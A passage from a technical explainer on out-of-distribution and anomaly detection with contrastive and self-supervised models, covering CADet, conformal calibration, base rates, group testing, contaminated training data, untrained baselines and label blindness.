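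(The published formula for in-similarity divides by *n*(*n* + 1), which is probably a misprint, because it would make the reported averages impossible with the 50 views they used.) The score is

$$\text{score}_C = m^{\text{in}} + \gamma\, m^{\text{out}}$$

A high CADet score means the image is familiar. The out-similarity has the opposite sign in CADet from the one it has in the loss, so being unlike the reference images makes an input look more anomalous, whereas in the loss it makes the input look more normal.

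The weight γ is necessary because the two similarities vary by very different amounts. Without OOD examples, there is no direct way to tune it, so Guille-Escuret and colleagues choose the value that gives both terms the same variance on a second set of held-out normal images:

$$\gamma = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(m^{\text{in}})}{\mathrm{Var}(m^{\text{out}})}}$$

On ImageNet, the variances were 0.000083 and 0.0017, which makes γ about 0.22. This is a reasonable default, but it assumes that a one-standard-deviation drop is equally suspicious in either similarity.

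They trained a network on ImageNet with a version of SimCLR and measured both similarities on ImageNet images, images from two sets of unseen classes, and adversarial images, which are ordinary images with small changes computed to make a classifier give the wrong answer. PGD, CW and FGSM are three methods of computing these changes. The first two columns of numbers in the table are their reported averages, and the last column is the sum of their averages for the two terms of the score. The loss column is an illustration calculated from their averages.

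| Images | In-similarity | Out-similarity | Implied contrastive loss | CADet score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (normal) | 0.972 | 0.321 | 0.37 | 1.043 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.969 | 0.275 | 0.26 | 1.030 |
| iNaturalist plants | 0.967 | 0.296 | 0.31 | 1.033 |
| PGD attack | 0.954 | 0.306 | 0.38 | 1.022 |
| CW attack | 0.954 | 0.302 | 0.37 | 1.021 |
| FGSM attack | 0.948 | 0.311 | 0.41 | 1.017 |

Unseen classes barely change the in-similarity. It is 0.003 lower for ImageNet-O than for ImageNet, about a third of a standard deviation, so the network matches two crops of an unfamiliar object almost as well as two crops of a familiar one. The out-similarity is 0.046 lower for ImageNet-O, or 1.1 standard deviations. The attacks mainly lower the in-similarity, by at least two standard deviations, and lower the out-similarity by less than half of one.

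### What the raw loss would have done

To calculate the implied loss, take the network's training temperature of 0.1 and 300 negatives, the number of reference images. For ImageNet, the gap between the two similarities is 0.651, so the loss is

$$\log\left(1 + 300\,e^{-0.651/0.1}\right) = \log(1.446) \approx 0.37$$

For ImageNet-O, the gap is 0.694 and the loss is log(1.290), or about 0.25. The raw loss would therefore rank the unseen classes as more normal than ImageNet. Changing the temperature or the number of negatives would change both losses but not their order, which depends only on the gap. The loss would do little better with the attacks. Views of an attacked image agree less with each other, which raises the loss, but they are also less like the reference images, which lowers it. For CW, the two effects almost exactly cancel.

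This is only an illustration, for two reasons:

- **The averages stand in for individual images.** At a temperature of 0.1, a single reference image with similarity 0.8 counts as much as 120 with the average similarity of 0.321. The true loss of an image depends heavily on its few closest negatives, which an average doesn't reveal.
- **The similarities come from the encoder's features.** Training applied the loss to the output of a further small network, the contrastive head, where the similarities would be different. Guille-Escuret and colleagues also tested with milder views than they trained with, using crops of a fixed size and no colour changes, which probably helps to explain why the in-similarities are so close to 1.

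The calculation shows that the loss could realistically fail with similarities of the size that real networks produce, but it doesn't establish that the loss would fail on ImageNet-O. An operator can check by computing the loss on a few hundred images of any unfamiliar kind and comparing it with the loss on held-out normal images.

### How well CADet detects

CADet's AUROC was 82.3% on ImageNet-O and 83.4% on iNaturalist plants. Without using labels, it averaged 82.9%, close to the best average of 85.1% among methods trained with labels. It did better than most of those methods on ImageNet-O and worse than most on iNaturalist. The CADet paper attributes the iNaturalist result to backgrounds that the plants share with ImageNet images.

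On adversarial images, CADet averaged 96.1% and the best competitor averaged 92.9%, even though the competitor had attacked images for tuning and CADet had none. The same CADet score averaged only 76.6% with a network trained on labels, so the contrastive training mattered as well as the formula. CSI would be a risky choice here because, as Guille-Escuret and colleagues note, adversarial changes typically lengthen embeddings, which would make CSI score an attacked image as more familiar.

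However, the attacks were designed to fool a separate classifier, not CADet. Detectors generally do much worse against inputs made to defeat them. In the simple model that Mirzaei and colleagues analyse, with anomalies at distance 4, noise of size 1 aimed at the detector raises the share of anomalies it misses from 2% to 16%.

CADet needs 50 passes through the network for each test image, though Guille-Escuret and colleagues found that using fewer views may not reduce accuracy much. They tested only one architecture, ResNet-50, and described CADet's performance as insufficient for real-world use.

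### Setting the threshold

An operator needs a threshold to decide when to raise an alarm, and an AUROC doesn't provide one. Held-out ID inputs are enough to set the threshold. The method below, conformal calibration, works with any anomaly score, including a raw loss.

1. Set aside ID inputs that played no part in training the network or choosing its settings. If the score needs stored negatives or reference images, take them from a separate set. Guille-Escuret and colleagues used 300 images for reference and 2,000 for calibration.
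2. Score each calibration input exactly as the detector will score new ones, with the same kinds of view, the same number of views and the same stored negatives.
3. For each new input *x*, count the calibration inputs that score at least as high, and compute a p-value. With *N* calibration inputs *c* and an anomaly score *a*,

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{c : a(c) \geq a(x)\}}{N+1}$$

4. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α, and flag every input whose p-value is at most α.

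If 30 of 2,000 calibration images score at least as high as a new image, the p-value is 31/2001, or about 1.5%, so the detector flags the new image at α = 5% but not at α = 1%. CADet uses the same formula but counts the calibration images whose familiarity scores are lower than the new image's. It leaves out ties, but counting them is safer. If a collapsed network gave every input the same score, a detector that left out ties would flag every input.

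The method works because a new ID input is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *N* + 1 scores, so the chance that it lands in the top 5% is at most 5%. This is true whatever the shape of the scores' distribution. It doesn't depend on the detector being good, either. A detector that assigned scores at random would have a 5% false-alarm rate but would catch only 5% of OOD inputs.

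The same rule can be written as a fixed threshold. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a study of robot safety, sorts the calibration scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position ⌈(1 − α)(*N* + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 2,000 scores and α = 5%, this is the 1,901st, and the detector flags any input with a higher score. With fewer than 99 calibration inputs, an α of 1% would require a position beyond the end of the list, so the detector could never raise an alarm.

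The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. For a single set, the true rate typically differs from 5% by about half a percentage point if the set has 2,000 inputs, and by about two points if it has 100. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) shows how to guarantee a false-alarm rate with a limited validation set, which requires a more cautious threshold.

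### When the calibration data is wrong

Training inputs don't work as a substitute for held-out data, because a network usually has a lower loss on inputs it trained on, which makes new ID inputs look anomalous by comparison. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that the p-values of new ID inputs are then too small, which produces more false alarms than intended. The problem is extreme for CSI, because each training image's nearest match in the training set is itself, with a similarity of 1.

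OOD inputs in the calibration set have the opposite effect, because they occupy the highest ranks and push the threshold up. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) analyses this effect. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 calibration images are unnoticed X-rays with the highest scores. At an α of 5%, 99 calibration scores lie above the threshold, but only 59 belong to normal images, so the false-alarm rate drops to about 3%. At 1%, only 19 scores lie above the threshold, all of them from X-rays. The detector would then almost never raise a false alarm, but it would also miss about half of new X-rays like those 40. The highest-scoring calibration inputs are therefore worth checking by hand before the threshold is fixed.

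The guarantee also fails if ID inputs change after calibration. For example, if an operator calibrates on summer photographs, snow may raise the scores of ordinary cars. Near-duplicates in the calibration set could also move the false-alarm rate much further from 5% than the half-point above suggests, because 2,000 frames from one video may contain little more information than a few dozen separate photographs.

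### Combining several scores

P-values put scores on a common scale, which helps when a detector has more than one. CSI has 12 scores, made up of a similarity, a length and a classifier output for each of four rotations. Tack and colleagues multiply the similarity by the length for each rotation, use averages over the training data to bring these products and the classifier outputs to a similar scale, and add them up. Reehorst and Schniter instead convert each score to a p-value and then to a *z*-value. For ID inputs, each *z*-value has a standard normal distribution, so a value far below zero suggests that the input is OOD.

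Adding *z*-values lets a positive value, which suggests that an image is ID, cancel a negative one, which suggests that it is OOD. Reehorst and Schniter's rule gives large negative values far more influence. In its simplest form, it ignores positive *z*-values and adds up the squares of the negative ones. For example, an image with *z*-values of −3 and +2 has a sum of −1. If the two scores were independent, about 24% of ID images would have a sum that low, but only about 0.4% would look as anomalous under the squared rule.

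Reehorst and Schniter's method outperformed CSI in tests where one data set was normal and another was OOD, and where one CIFAR-10 class was left out of training. Their theory assumes that the scores are independent, which they don't expect to be true in practice. An operator should therefore calibrate the combined score on held-out ID inputs, as with any other score.

### When OOD inputs are rare

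The chance that an input is OOD depends on the base rate, which is how common OOD inputs are, so a p-value of 1.5% does not mean that the input has a 98.5% chance of being OOD. AUROC and FPR95 do not take the base rate into account either.

Suppose a detector processes 100,000 inputs, 100 of which are OOD. It catches 80% of the OOD inputs and has a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| | OOD | ID | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
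| **Flagged** | 80 | 4,995 | 5,075 |
| **Accepted** | 20 | 94,905 | 94,925 |
| **Total** | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 1.6% of the alarms are real. If a person needs a minute to check each one, checking them all takes 85 hours and finds 80 OOD inputs. Reviewers may well start to ignore the alarms.

A detector that catches 80% of OOD inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate is fairly good. If ID and OOD scores were both normally distributed with the same spread, its AUROC would be about 96%. Under the same assumptions, CADet's AUROC of 82.3% on ImageNet-O would correspond to catching only 37% of OOD inputs at that false-alarm rate.

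An operator may care more about the share of alarms that are false than about the share of ID inputs that trigger one. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) explains that conformal p-values can control the first share as well. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of *m* inputs from lowest to highest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most *kq*/*m*, and flags the first *k* inputs. On average, at most a share *q* of the alarms are then false.

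This is difficult when anomalies are rare. To raise 100 alarms among 100,000 inputs with at most 20% of them false, the procedure needs p-values of 0.0002 or less. With 2,000 calibration inputs, the lowest possible p-value is 1/2001, or about 0.0005, so the procedure would usually flag nothing. It would need at least 4,999 calibration inputs to reach 0.0002. The detector would also have to catch 80 OOD inputs while flagging only about 20 of the 99,900 ID inputs, a false-alarm rate of 0.02%. Calibration can't make the detector that accurate, but it does keep an operator from trusting alarms that are mostly false.

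### Testing inputs in groups

Unfamiliar inputs sometimes arrive together, for example when a camera breaks or a hospital installs a new scanner. A detector can then test several inputs at once. Guille-Escuret and colleagues did this with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarities within two groups with the similarities between them. If *X* and *X*′ are random ID images, *Y* and *Y*′ are random images from the new source, and *k* is the similarity,

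$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[k(X,X') + k(Y,Y') - 2k(X,Y)\big]$$

Suppose ID images have an average similarity of 0.32 to one another. A new group of ID images should then give 0.32 + 0.32 − 0.64, or 0. If the new images are X-rays with an average similarity of 0.45 to one another and 0.28 to the ID images, the result is 0.32 + 0.45 − 0.56, or 0.21. As in CADet, low similarity to the ID data counts as evidence of an anomaly.

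The MMD-CC test (for "clean calibration") checks whether a new group's MMD is unusually high. It pools two groups of ID images and splits them at random many times, measuring the MMD between the two halves each time to see how much it varies by chance. The p-value is the share of splits with an MMD at least as high as the new group's, with 1 added to both counts as before. The standard test mixes the new images into the pool instead, which makes it less reliable for small groups.

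The table shows the AUROC of MMD-CC with their contrastive network.

| Images per group | ImageNet-O | iNaturalist plants | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.3% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| 5 | 73.2% | 99.2% | 84.0% |
| 10 | 88.0% | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| 20 | 97.7% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

On ImageNet-O, testing three images together gave a lower AUROC than CADet gets from a single image, but testing 20 together gave a much higher AUROC. The iNaturalist results are partly due to the choice of data, because every image shows a plant. The images in a group are therefore unusually similar, which raises the MMD.

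These results also depend on every image in a group coming from the same source, which Guille-Escuret and colleagues call unrealistic for most detection tasks. If all 100 OOD inputs in the base-rate example came from one broken camera and arrived in a row, they could fill five of the 5,000 groups of 20, and a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 250 false alarms instead of 4,995. If the OOD inputs were scattered at random, almost every group that contained one would also contain 19 normal inputs, and the test would probably miss it.

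Testing large groups can also reveal differences too small to matter for any single input. Researchers collected the photographs in CIFAR-10.1 as a fresh sample from the same distribution as CIFAR-10. At a significance level of 5%, MMD-CC distinguished the two datasets in 15% of trials with 50 images per group, and in 99.7% with 500. An operator who tests hundreds of inputs at a time should therefore expect alarms for harmless changes, such as slightly different lighting. The operator should also check how often the test flags groups of normal inputs from different days.

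## Checking that the model has learned the normal data

A calibrated threshold keeps false alarms near the chosen rate even if the model does its task badly, so an acceptable false-alarm rate doesn't show that the model has learned anything. To check whether it has, an operator can compare the loss on training data, on held-out normal data, and on held-out inputs from each rare subgroup that matters, such as green cars. Every measurement must use the same kind of views and, for a contrastive loss, the same kind of stored negatives.

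The table gives invented losses for a model that predicts which of four rotations a program applied to a car photograph. A model that assigns equal probability to each rotation has a loss of log 4, or 1.39.

| | Training cars | Held-out cars | Held-out green cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned well | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Overfitted | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Underfitted | 1.25 | 1.27 | 1.28 |
| Weak on a subgroup | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.90 |

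An overfitted model has memorised details of particular training photographs. Its loss is then much higher on new photographs of cars than on the training photographs, so the loss on new cars is closer to the loss on OOD inputs. Training on more data or for less time may help.

If a model trained on images of cars is underfitted, it does little better than guessing even on cars, so its loss on an X-ray may be about the same. Longer training or a larger network may fix this, unless the task is impossible for the data, as when a classifier has to distinguish an 8 from its mirror image.

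A model that is weak on a subgroup can raise many false alarms there even when the overall false-alarm rate looks normal. Suppose 10% of cars are green and 30% of green cars trigger an alarm. The overall rate is still 5% if about 2% of the other cars trigger one. Measuring the rate for green cars takes a fair number of them. With 50 green cars and a true rate of 5%, anything from zero to six alarms would be unsurprising. The weak subgroup can also be a common one. In the earlier example with random negatives, red cars had the higher loss because they were common.

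The loss should also be stable. If several copies of the model, trained from different random initial weights, give the same car very different losses, the car's anomaly score depends partly on chance. The copies' 95th-percentile losses are worth comparing as well as their averages, because the highest losses on normal inputs determine the threshold.

### When the normal data is varied

A model has more to learn when the normal data contains many kinds of input. Qiu and colleagues tested this with NeuTraL AD, which uses its training loss as its anomaly score. They first treated one class as normal and the rest as anomalies, then treated all classes but one as normal. The table compares NeuTraL AD's average AUROC with that of LOF (local outlier factor), a much older method that compares the density of data around an input with the density around its nearest neighbours.

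| Data | NeuTraL AD, one normal class | NeuTraL AD, all but one normal | LOF, one normal class | LOF, all but one normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken Arabic digits | 98.9% | 85.1% | 98.3% | 93.1% |
| Aircraft-handling signals | 94.5% | 74.8% | 89.2% | 71.2% |
| Pen movements | 99.3% | 87.4% | 97.8% | 90.3% |
| Epilepsy data | 92.6% | 80.5% | 56.1% | 54.7% |
| Racket sports | 86.5% | 80.0% | 57.4% | 59.4% |

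On the spoken digits, LOF performed best when more than three digits were treated as normal, probably because it uses only an input's neighbourhood, which changes little when the data gains a new class elsewhere. Performance dropped more for methods that model all the normal data at once. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a single boundary around the normal data, fell from 95.3% to 60.2%. NeuTraL AD held up best of the neural methods that Qiu and colleagues tested on the digits.

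NeuTraL AD may have failed to learn the varied data, but these drops could also have occurred because the anomalies changed. When nine digits are normal, every anomaly is the tenth digit, which may share sounds with several of the nine. A model that has learned nine digits well may therefore also do its task well on the tenth. The loss on held-out normal recordings would help to separate the two explanations. If it rose sharply as digits were added, the model was fitting the normal data poorly, but if it stayed low, the loss on the anomalies must have fallen.

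### Anomalies in the training data

Few operators can check every photograph in a large collection. If some X-rays are mixed in with the car photographs, the model trains on them too, and its loss on them may fall along with its loss on the cars.

In *E3Outlier* (2022), Wang, Zeng and colleagues argue that even when the training data contains anomalies, training favours the normal inputs, or inliers, which are the majority. They call this "inlier priority", an idea they introduced in 2019 in *Effective End-to-end Unsupervised Outlier Detection via Inlier Priority of Discriminative Network*. Their main method trains a classifier on contaminated data to recognise which transformation was applied to each input, then looks for the anomalies in that same data. Their baseline score is the average probability the classifier gives to the correct transformation, which falls as the loss rises.

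Their argument concerns the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the network's weights. Take the last-layer weights for transformation *c*, one of *K*. An image *x* that has received this transformation contributes

$$\big(P_c(x) - 1\big)\,h(x)$$

where *P*<sub>c</sub> is the probability the network gives to the right answer and *h* is the output of the hidden layer. While the weights are still random, *P*<sub>c</sub> is about 1/*K* for every image and the hidden outputs average about one half. All images therefore push the weights in much the same direction and about equally hard. The contributions of *N* images add up to a gradient about *N* times as long as one image's, so its squared length grows with *N*². The ratio for the two groups is

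$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla_{\text{in}}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla_{\text{out}}\rVert^2} \approx \left(\frac{N_{\text{in}}}{N_{\text{out}}}\right)^2$$

If 5% of the training images are outliers, the ratio of the squared lengths is (95/5)², or 361 to 1, and the lengths themselves differ by a factor of 19. If 10% are outliers, the squared ratio is 81 to 1 and the lengths differ by a factor of 9.

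The derivation assumes a network with one hidden layer, sigmoid units and random weights, and covers only the last layer. It also leaves out images given other transformations, although they affect the same weights through the cross-entropy loss.

Even if the ratio is right, it doesn't explain why outliers would keep a high loss. If all images push the weights in the same direction, a step that lowers the loss on cars lowers it on X-rays too. Wang and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. For each image, they calculated how far the network's actual update went in the direction that would reduce that image's loss fastest. At the start of training, where the derivation applies, the average was about the same for inliers and outliers, and it became larger for inliers only later.

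The difference therefore seems to depend on gradients coming to point in different directions. *Unleashing the Potential of Unsupervised Deep Outlier Detection through Automated Training Stopping* (2023) argues that inliers resemble one another, so their gradients mostly point the same way, while the gradients of scattered outliers oppose each other. A hundred gradients of length 1 add up to a vector of length 100 if they all point the same way, but only about 10 if their directions are random. So contamination is probably more harmful when the anomalies are alike, such as a batch of X-rays from one hospital.

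One reviewer of the conference version called the derivation's conclusion trivial and asked what happens later in training (NeurIPS, 2019). As the network learns the inliers, each one's gradient shrinks, and a large enough network will start to fit the outliers. With 5% contamination and gradients that point in the same direction within each group, the two groups' total gradients would be equal in size once an average inlier's gradient was 1/19 the size of an outlier's. In the published decision, the area chair agreed that the result about gradient size was "seemingly quite obvious" and expected autoencoders to prioritize inliers too.

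*GradStop* (2024) tracks the ratio of the two gradients' lengths through training and derives a condition under which inlier priority strengthens. In *What Drives the Inlier-Memorization Effect?*, Kim and Kim (2026) prove that this priority exists for a limited period in a simple autoencoder where only the first layer trains and the normal data forms clusters. They call an outlier well separated if its abnormal part is longer than δ + 2ε, where δ is the distance between the two closest cluster centres and ε is an upper bound on how far any normal input lies from its cluster's centre.

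Under some further conditions, there are two training steps, *T*₁ and *T*₂, between which every normal input has a lower reconstruction error than every well-separated outlier. The guarantee lasts longer when outliers are rare, clusters are compact and similar in size, and the initial weights already capture some of the clusters' structure. It doesn't cover a fully trained model, though the gap may last beyond *T*₂ in practice. Kim and Kim also warn that the model may misclassify small normal clusters as outliers, so inlier priority can cause false alarms on green cars for the same reason that it helps to catch X-rays.

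In CIFAR-10 tests by Yousef and colleagues, contaminating the training data with 10% outliers lowered plain SimCLR's AUROC by about 21 points. For text, however, Manolache and colleagues report that their word-replacement detector, trained with 10% outliers, still did better than all the other methods did when trained with none. The SimCLR score was a feature distance and the text score came from the training task, but the data and networks also differed, so this comparison isn't good evidence that losses are more robust than features.

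An operator can test whether the model learns anomalies in its training data by adding artificial ones, first as 1% of the training set and then as 5%, and plotting their loss during training alongside the loss on held-out normal inputs. If the two curves converge, stopping training earlier may preserve the gap. But stopping earlier also gives the model less time to learn rare normal inputs, so the operator needs to check the subgroup losses again at the new stopping point.

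### Detectors that skip this training

Three studies suggest that training a network on the normal data matters less than the field's emphasis on it implies, but all three mainly tested features rather than the loss.

In *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?*, Yi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used networks whose weights stayed random. For tables, they passed each row through one random layer, then measured the Mahalanobis distance of the result from normal reference rows. Across 47 data sets, this method's AUROC averaged 86.4%, compared with 86.3% for the best trained network and 82.9% for an ordinary autoencoder. The differences from the leading methods were not statistically significant.

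This detector still learns something from normal data, because it estimates a mean and covariance from half of the normal rows. Those statistics account for much of its performance. Mahalanobis distance on the raw columns, without a network, reached 82.4%.

An untrained convolutional network with the same kind of score reached 92.9% on the industrial photographs of MVTec-AD. De Haan and Löwe got a lower result, 90.1%, on the same products with the contrastive loss of a trained model, although the studies used different image sizes and scoring methods. The best pretrained features reached 99.2%. On VisA, another industrial dataset, the untrained network reached 87.3% and the best pretrained features reached 98.2%.

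The architecture matters a lot when nothing is trained. Yi and colleagues also tested six other detectors with random weights in their standard networks. These detectors' average AUROC across both collections ranged from 60.8% to 79.5%, compared with 90.4% for Yi and colleagues' own network. A weak result from one untrained network is therefore poor evidence that a task requires training.

The loss is different, because an untrained network has not learned to do its task better on normal inputs than on others. Training separated NeuTraL AD's scores for normal and anomalous recordings, and it made the predictor's error useful on the driving videos that Pavuluri and colleagues studied. But neither result shows that a trained network's loss works better than a good distance score.

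Instead of training a network on the normal data, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2021), in *Do We Really Need to Learn Representations from In-domain Data*, used one pretrained without labels on ImageNet with SimCLRv2. They kept its weights fixed and fitted a Mahalanobis score to its features of the normal images. The table compares the AUROC of this method with the best result they list for a self-supervised network trained on the normal data.

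| Test | ImageNet features | Best network trained on the normal data |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one class normal | 93.8% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-100, one group of classes normal | 92.6% | 89.6% |
| Cats and dogs, one of them normal | 94.8% | 89.6% |
| All of CIFAR-10 normal, CIFAR-100 OOD | 81.7% | 90.6% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the benefits of training on the normal data "may be marginal". Their results support this when one class is normal, but not in the last test, where the normal data has ten classes and the OOD images are similar in style. ImageNet also contains many animals and vehicles like those in the tests, so the pretrained network had probably already learned features that distinguish the classes treated as unfamiliar. Manolache and colleagues avoided pretraining their text detector for this reason. Features learned from ImageNet can help an operator find unusual photographs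 of everyday objects, but they may not help with X-rays or engine parts.

The third study, *Understanding the limitations of self-supervised learning for tabular anomaly detection*, found that raw columns worked at least as well as learned features on 26 data sets. This result is relevant to the first check in this section because the researchers chose the models with the lowest loss on held-out normal rows. A low held-out loss was not enough to make the learned features better than the raw columns.

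On one data set of network connections, all the simple detectors scored between 87.9% and 100% using the raw columns. A nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC was only 71.8% on features from a network that had learned to recognise rotations of the rows. A classifier given labelled attacks still reached 99% on the same features, so they still contained the information needed to detect the attacks. But the network had added irrelevant directions that distorted the distances between rows. Across the data sets, discarding the 10% of directions with the most variation recovered much of the lost performance.

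Self-supervised features did work better than the raw columns on some artificial anomalies. Contrastive features helped when anomalies departed from their local cluster, and features from rotation or mask prediction helped when anomalies broke the usual relationships between columns. The 26 data sets were also fairly small, which may have put neural networks at a disadvantage.

For the loss itself, the study cites a 2022 comparison by Reiss and colleagues, who ran GOAD and internal contrastive learning with each method's original score, which comes from the training task. Nearest neighbours on the raw columns did best. The number of neighbours wasn't tuned, so that choice gave nearest neighbours no unfair advantage.

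### Controls for a new detector

A builder can find out whether training and the loss are both worth having by running three controls on the same held-out normal inputs and the same anomalies, real or artificial:

1. **An untrained copy of the network.** Keep the architecture, the views and the scoring rule, and average the results over several sets of random weights. If the untrained loss already has an AUROC of 80%, training deserves credit only for the improvement beyond that. An untrained loss can beat guessing when the anomalies are simply harder inputs, and can do worse when they are easier. Score the untrained features with Mahalanobis distance too, since they may work when the untrained loss does not.
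2. **A neighbour method on the raw inputs.** For tables and short time series, try both LOF and the distance to the nearest normal inputs, with the columns on a common scale. LOF would have been the better choice for nine spoken digits, but on the epilepsy data it was barely better than guessing. Distances between raw pixels are usually a weak baseline for photographs, except simple ones.
3. **A general pretrained model.** Leave its weights fixed and fit a distance score to its features of the normal data. Details of preparation can matter as much as the model. When Xiao and colleagues enlarged small images by repeating pixels instead of using smooth interpolation, AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell from 92.6% to 80.7%. For tables, ICLAD, which trains once on synthetic detection problems, can serve as this control.

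If a control does as well as the trained loss across repeated runs, the control is usually the better detector to deploy, because it needs less training and has fewer settings to get wrong. If the trained loss detects anomalies better on average but misses some that a control catches, the builder can convert both scores to p-values, combine them, and calibrate the combined score on fresh normal data.

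## Unfamiliar inputs that share the features the model learned

Even a model that does its training task well on every kind of normal input can give an unfamiliar input a low loss if that input differs from the training data only in something the task doesn't require. Suppose a model trains on photographs of faces with various expressions, none of them angry, and learns to match two crops of the same photograph. It can do this by recognising the person, because both crops show the same skin, hair and bone structure. This works just as well on an angry face, so the loss stays low and the detector accepts the photograph.

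The losses on angry faces have much the same distribution as the losses on the other faces, so neither more training nor a different threshold would help separate them.

### The label blindness theorem

Yang and colleagues, who introduced the adjacent OOD test, call this failure label blindness and proved in 2025 that it must occur under certain conditions. In their theorem, an input *x* has two independent parts, *x*₁ and *x*₂. In the example, *x*₁ is the person's identity and *x*₂ is the expression. The right answer to the training task, *y*₁, depends only on *x*₁. The network turns the input into a representation *z*, which is sufficient for the task if the input has nothing to add about the answer once *z* is known. Many representations are sufficient, including an exact copy of the input. The theorem assumes that training finds a sufficient representation that minimises

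$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y_1)$$

where *I* is mutual information. The first term is the amount of information that *z* keeps about the input, the second is the amount that is useful for the task, and β sets the balance between them. The theorem states that any such representation has

$$I(x_2;z) = 0$$

so it contains no information about the expression.

Suppose there are 1,024 equally common people and four equally common expressions. Identifying a person takes 10 bits and identifying an expression takes 2. A representation that keeps only the identity has a loss of 10 − 10β, while one that keeps both has a loss of 12 − 10β. The two are equally good for the task, but the second always has a loss 2 bits higher because it stores the expression, which the task doesn't use. A representation that drops part of the identity isn't sufficient for the task.

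Yang and colleagues use a lemma about filtering to show that the choice of normal classes makes no difference. Suppose an operator trains only on happy and sad faces. Because expression is independent of identity, removing the other expressions leaves the same people in the same proportions. The task is unchanged, so training puts no more pressure on the model than before to preserve expression or learn what happy and sad faces have in common.

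They also prove that a finite random sample always has some chance of missing a class, so an operator can never be certain that the training data covers every class. The proof doesn't show how large this chance is, but it is clearly high in some cases. For example, a collection of medical images made today can't contain diseases that appear later.

### When the two parts are not quite independent

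Identity and expression are unlikely to be perfectly independent in real photographs, so Yang and colleagues extend the argument with Fano's inequality. If *e* is the event that a prediction of the label *y* from *z* is wrong, then

$$H_b(e) + P(e)\log(|\mathcal{Y}|-1) \;\geq\; H(y) - I(z;y)$$

where *H*(*y*) is the entropy of the label, |𝒴| is the number of possible labels, and *H*<sub>b</sub> is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. The less information *z* has about the label, the more errors any prediction from it must make.

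A detector only has to decide whether the expression is new, so there are two possible answers and the second term on the left is zero. If half of the test photographs show a new expression, the right-hand side is 1 bit minus the information that *z* contains about whether the expression is new. With 0.1 bits of information, the detector must get at least 32% of its decisions wrong. With 0.01 bits, it must get at least 44% wrong, compared with 50% for guessing.

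The inequality guarantees errors when there is too little information, but a particular score may still fail to use the information when there is plenty.

### Whether real networks meet the conditions

The theorem depends most on compression, meaning that training removes whatever information the task doesn't need. Yang and colleagues think this is generally true of deep networks, but the SimCLR loss has no term that penalises extra information. A network's random initial weights already pass on much of the input. For example, the untrained networks in the previous section detected many industrial defects. Training can make the representation useful without removing the information the task doesn't need.

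In *Domain Feature Collapse*, a follow-up from December 2025, Yang, Kar and colleagues concede that full compression may not occur in practice, possibly because of surplus network capacity or a lack of regularisation. They maintain that some compression always occurs. That supports the approximate version of label blindness, but it doesn't establish how much information about any particular feature survives.

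A contrastive task also doesn't fit the condition that the answer depends only on *x*₁. The best critic for InfoNCE uses everything that two views share, and two crops of a smiling face may both show signs of the smile. In the example with 1,024 people and four expressions, the density ratio is 1,024 if the critic uses identity alone and 4,096 if it also uses expression. With 255 negatives, the approximation log(1 + 255/*r*) gives a loss of 0.22 in the first case and 0.06 in the second, while guessing gives 5.55. Learning the expression therefore reduces the loss by only 0.16, compared with 5.32 for learning the identity, so a real network may never learn it. The condition is more realistic for rotation prediction, because a person's expression gives almost no information about which way up the photograph is.

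Training also doesn't determine how an encoder treats inputs that it never sees. An encoder could give happy and sad versions of a face the same representation and still give an angry version a different one. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that *z* has no information about any expression therefore holds only if the encoder ignores new expressions as it ignores known ones. This is plausible for an angry face, which differs from the happy and sad ones mainly in the eyebrows and mouth, but much less so for an input as different from a face as a chest X-ray.

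Fitting a linear classifier to a model's features can show how much class information they retain. Tack and colleagues trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 without labels. A linear classifier then trained with labels on SimCLR's features recognised the ten classes with 90.5% accuracy. On that data, matching crops evidently required much of the information that distinguishes a frog from a lorry, so label blindness is a matter of degree and depends on the data.

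### Tests with held-out classes

Yang and colleagues ran their adjacent OOD test on three data sets to find out how much this matters in practice. They used the car photographs described in the first section, about 36,000 faces with seven expressions, and 101,000 photographs of 101 kinds of food. For each data set, they held out a random quarter of the classes, and they repeated each experiment with three different splits. The table shows the average AUROC.

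| Method | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained with labels | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis distance (SSD) | 55.0% | 52.7% | 64.4% |
| SimCLR, nearest-neighbour distance | 52.0% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Rotation prediction, Mahalanobis distance | 46.6% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Diffusion model, reconstruction error | 54.7% | 53.8% | 52.9% |

The labelled classifier's score was its highest class probability. It did better than every unlabelled method in the table, but still not well, with an FPR95 between 81% and 89%.

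The SimCLR results match the prediction of approximate blindness. Its score of 55.0% on faces differs from guessing by no more than the variation between splits, while its 64.4% on food shows that the features carried some information about the dish. In the researchers' example map of which parts of a face most affected SimCLR's representation, the eyebrows and mouth did not stand out.

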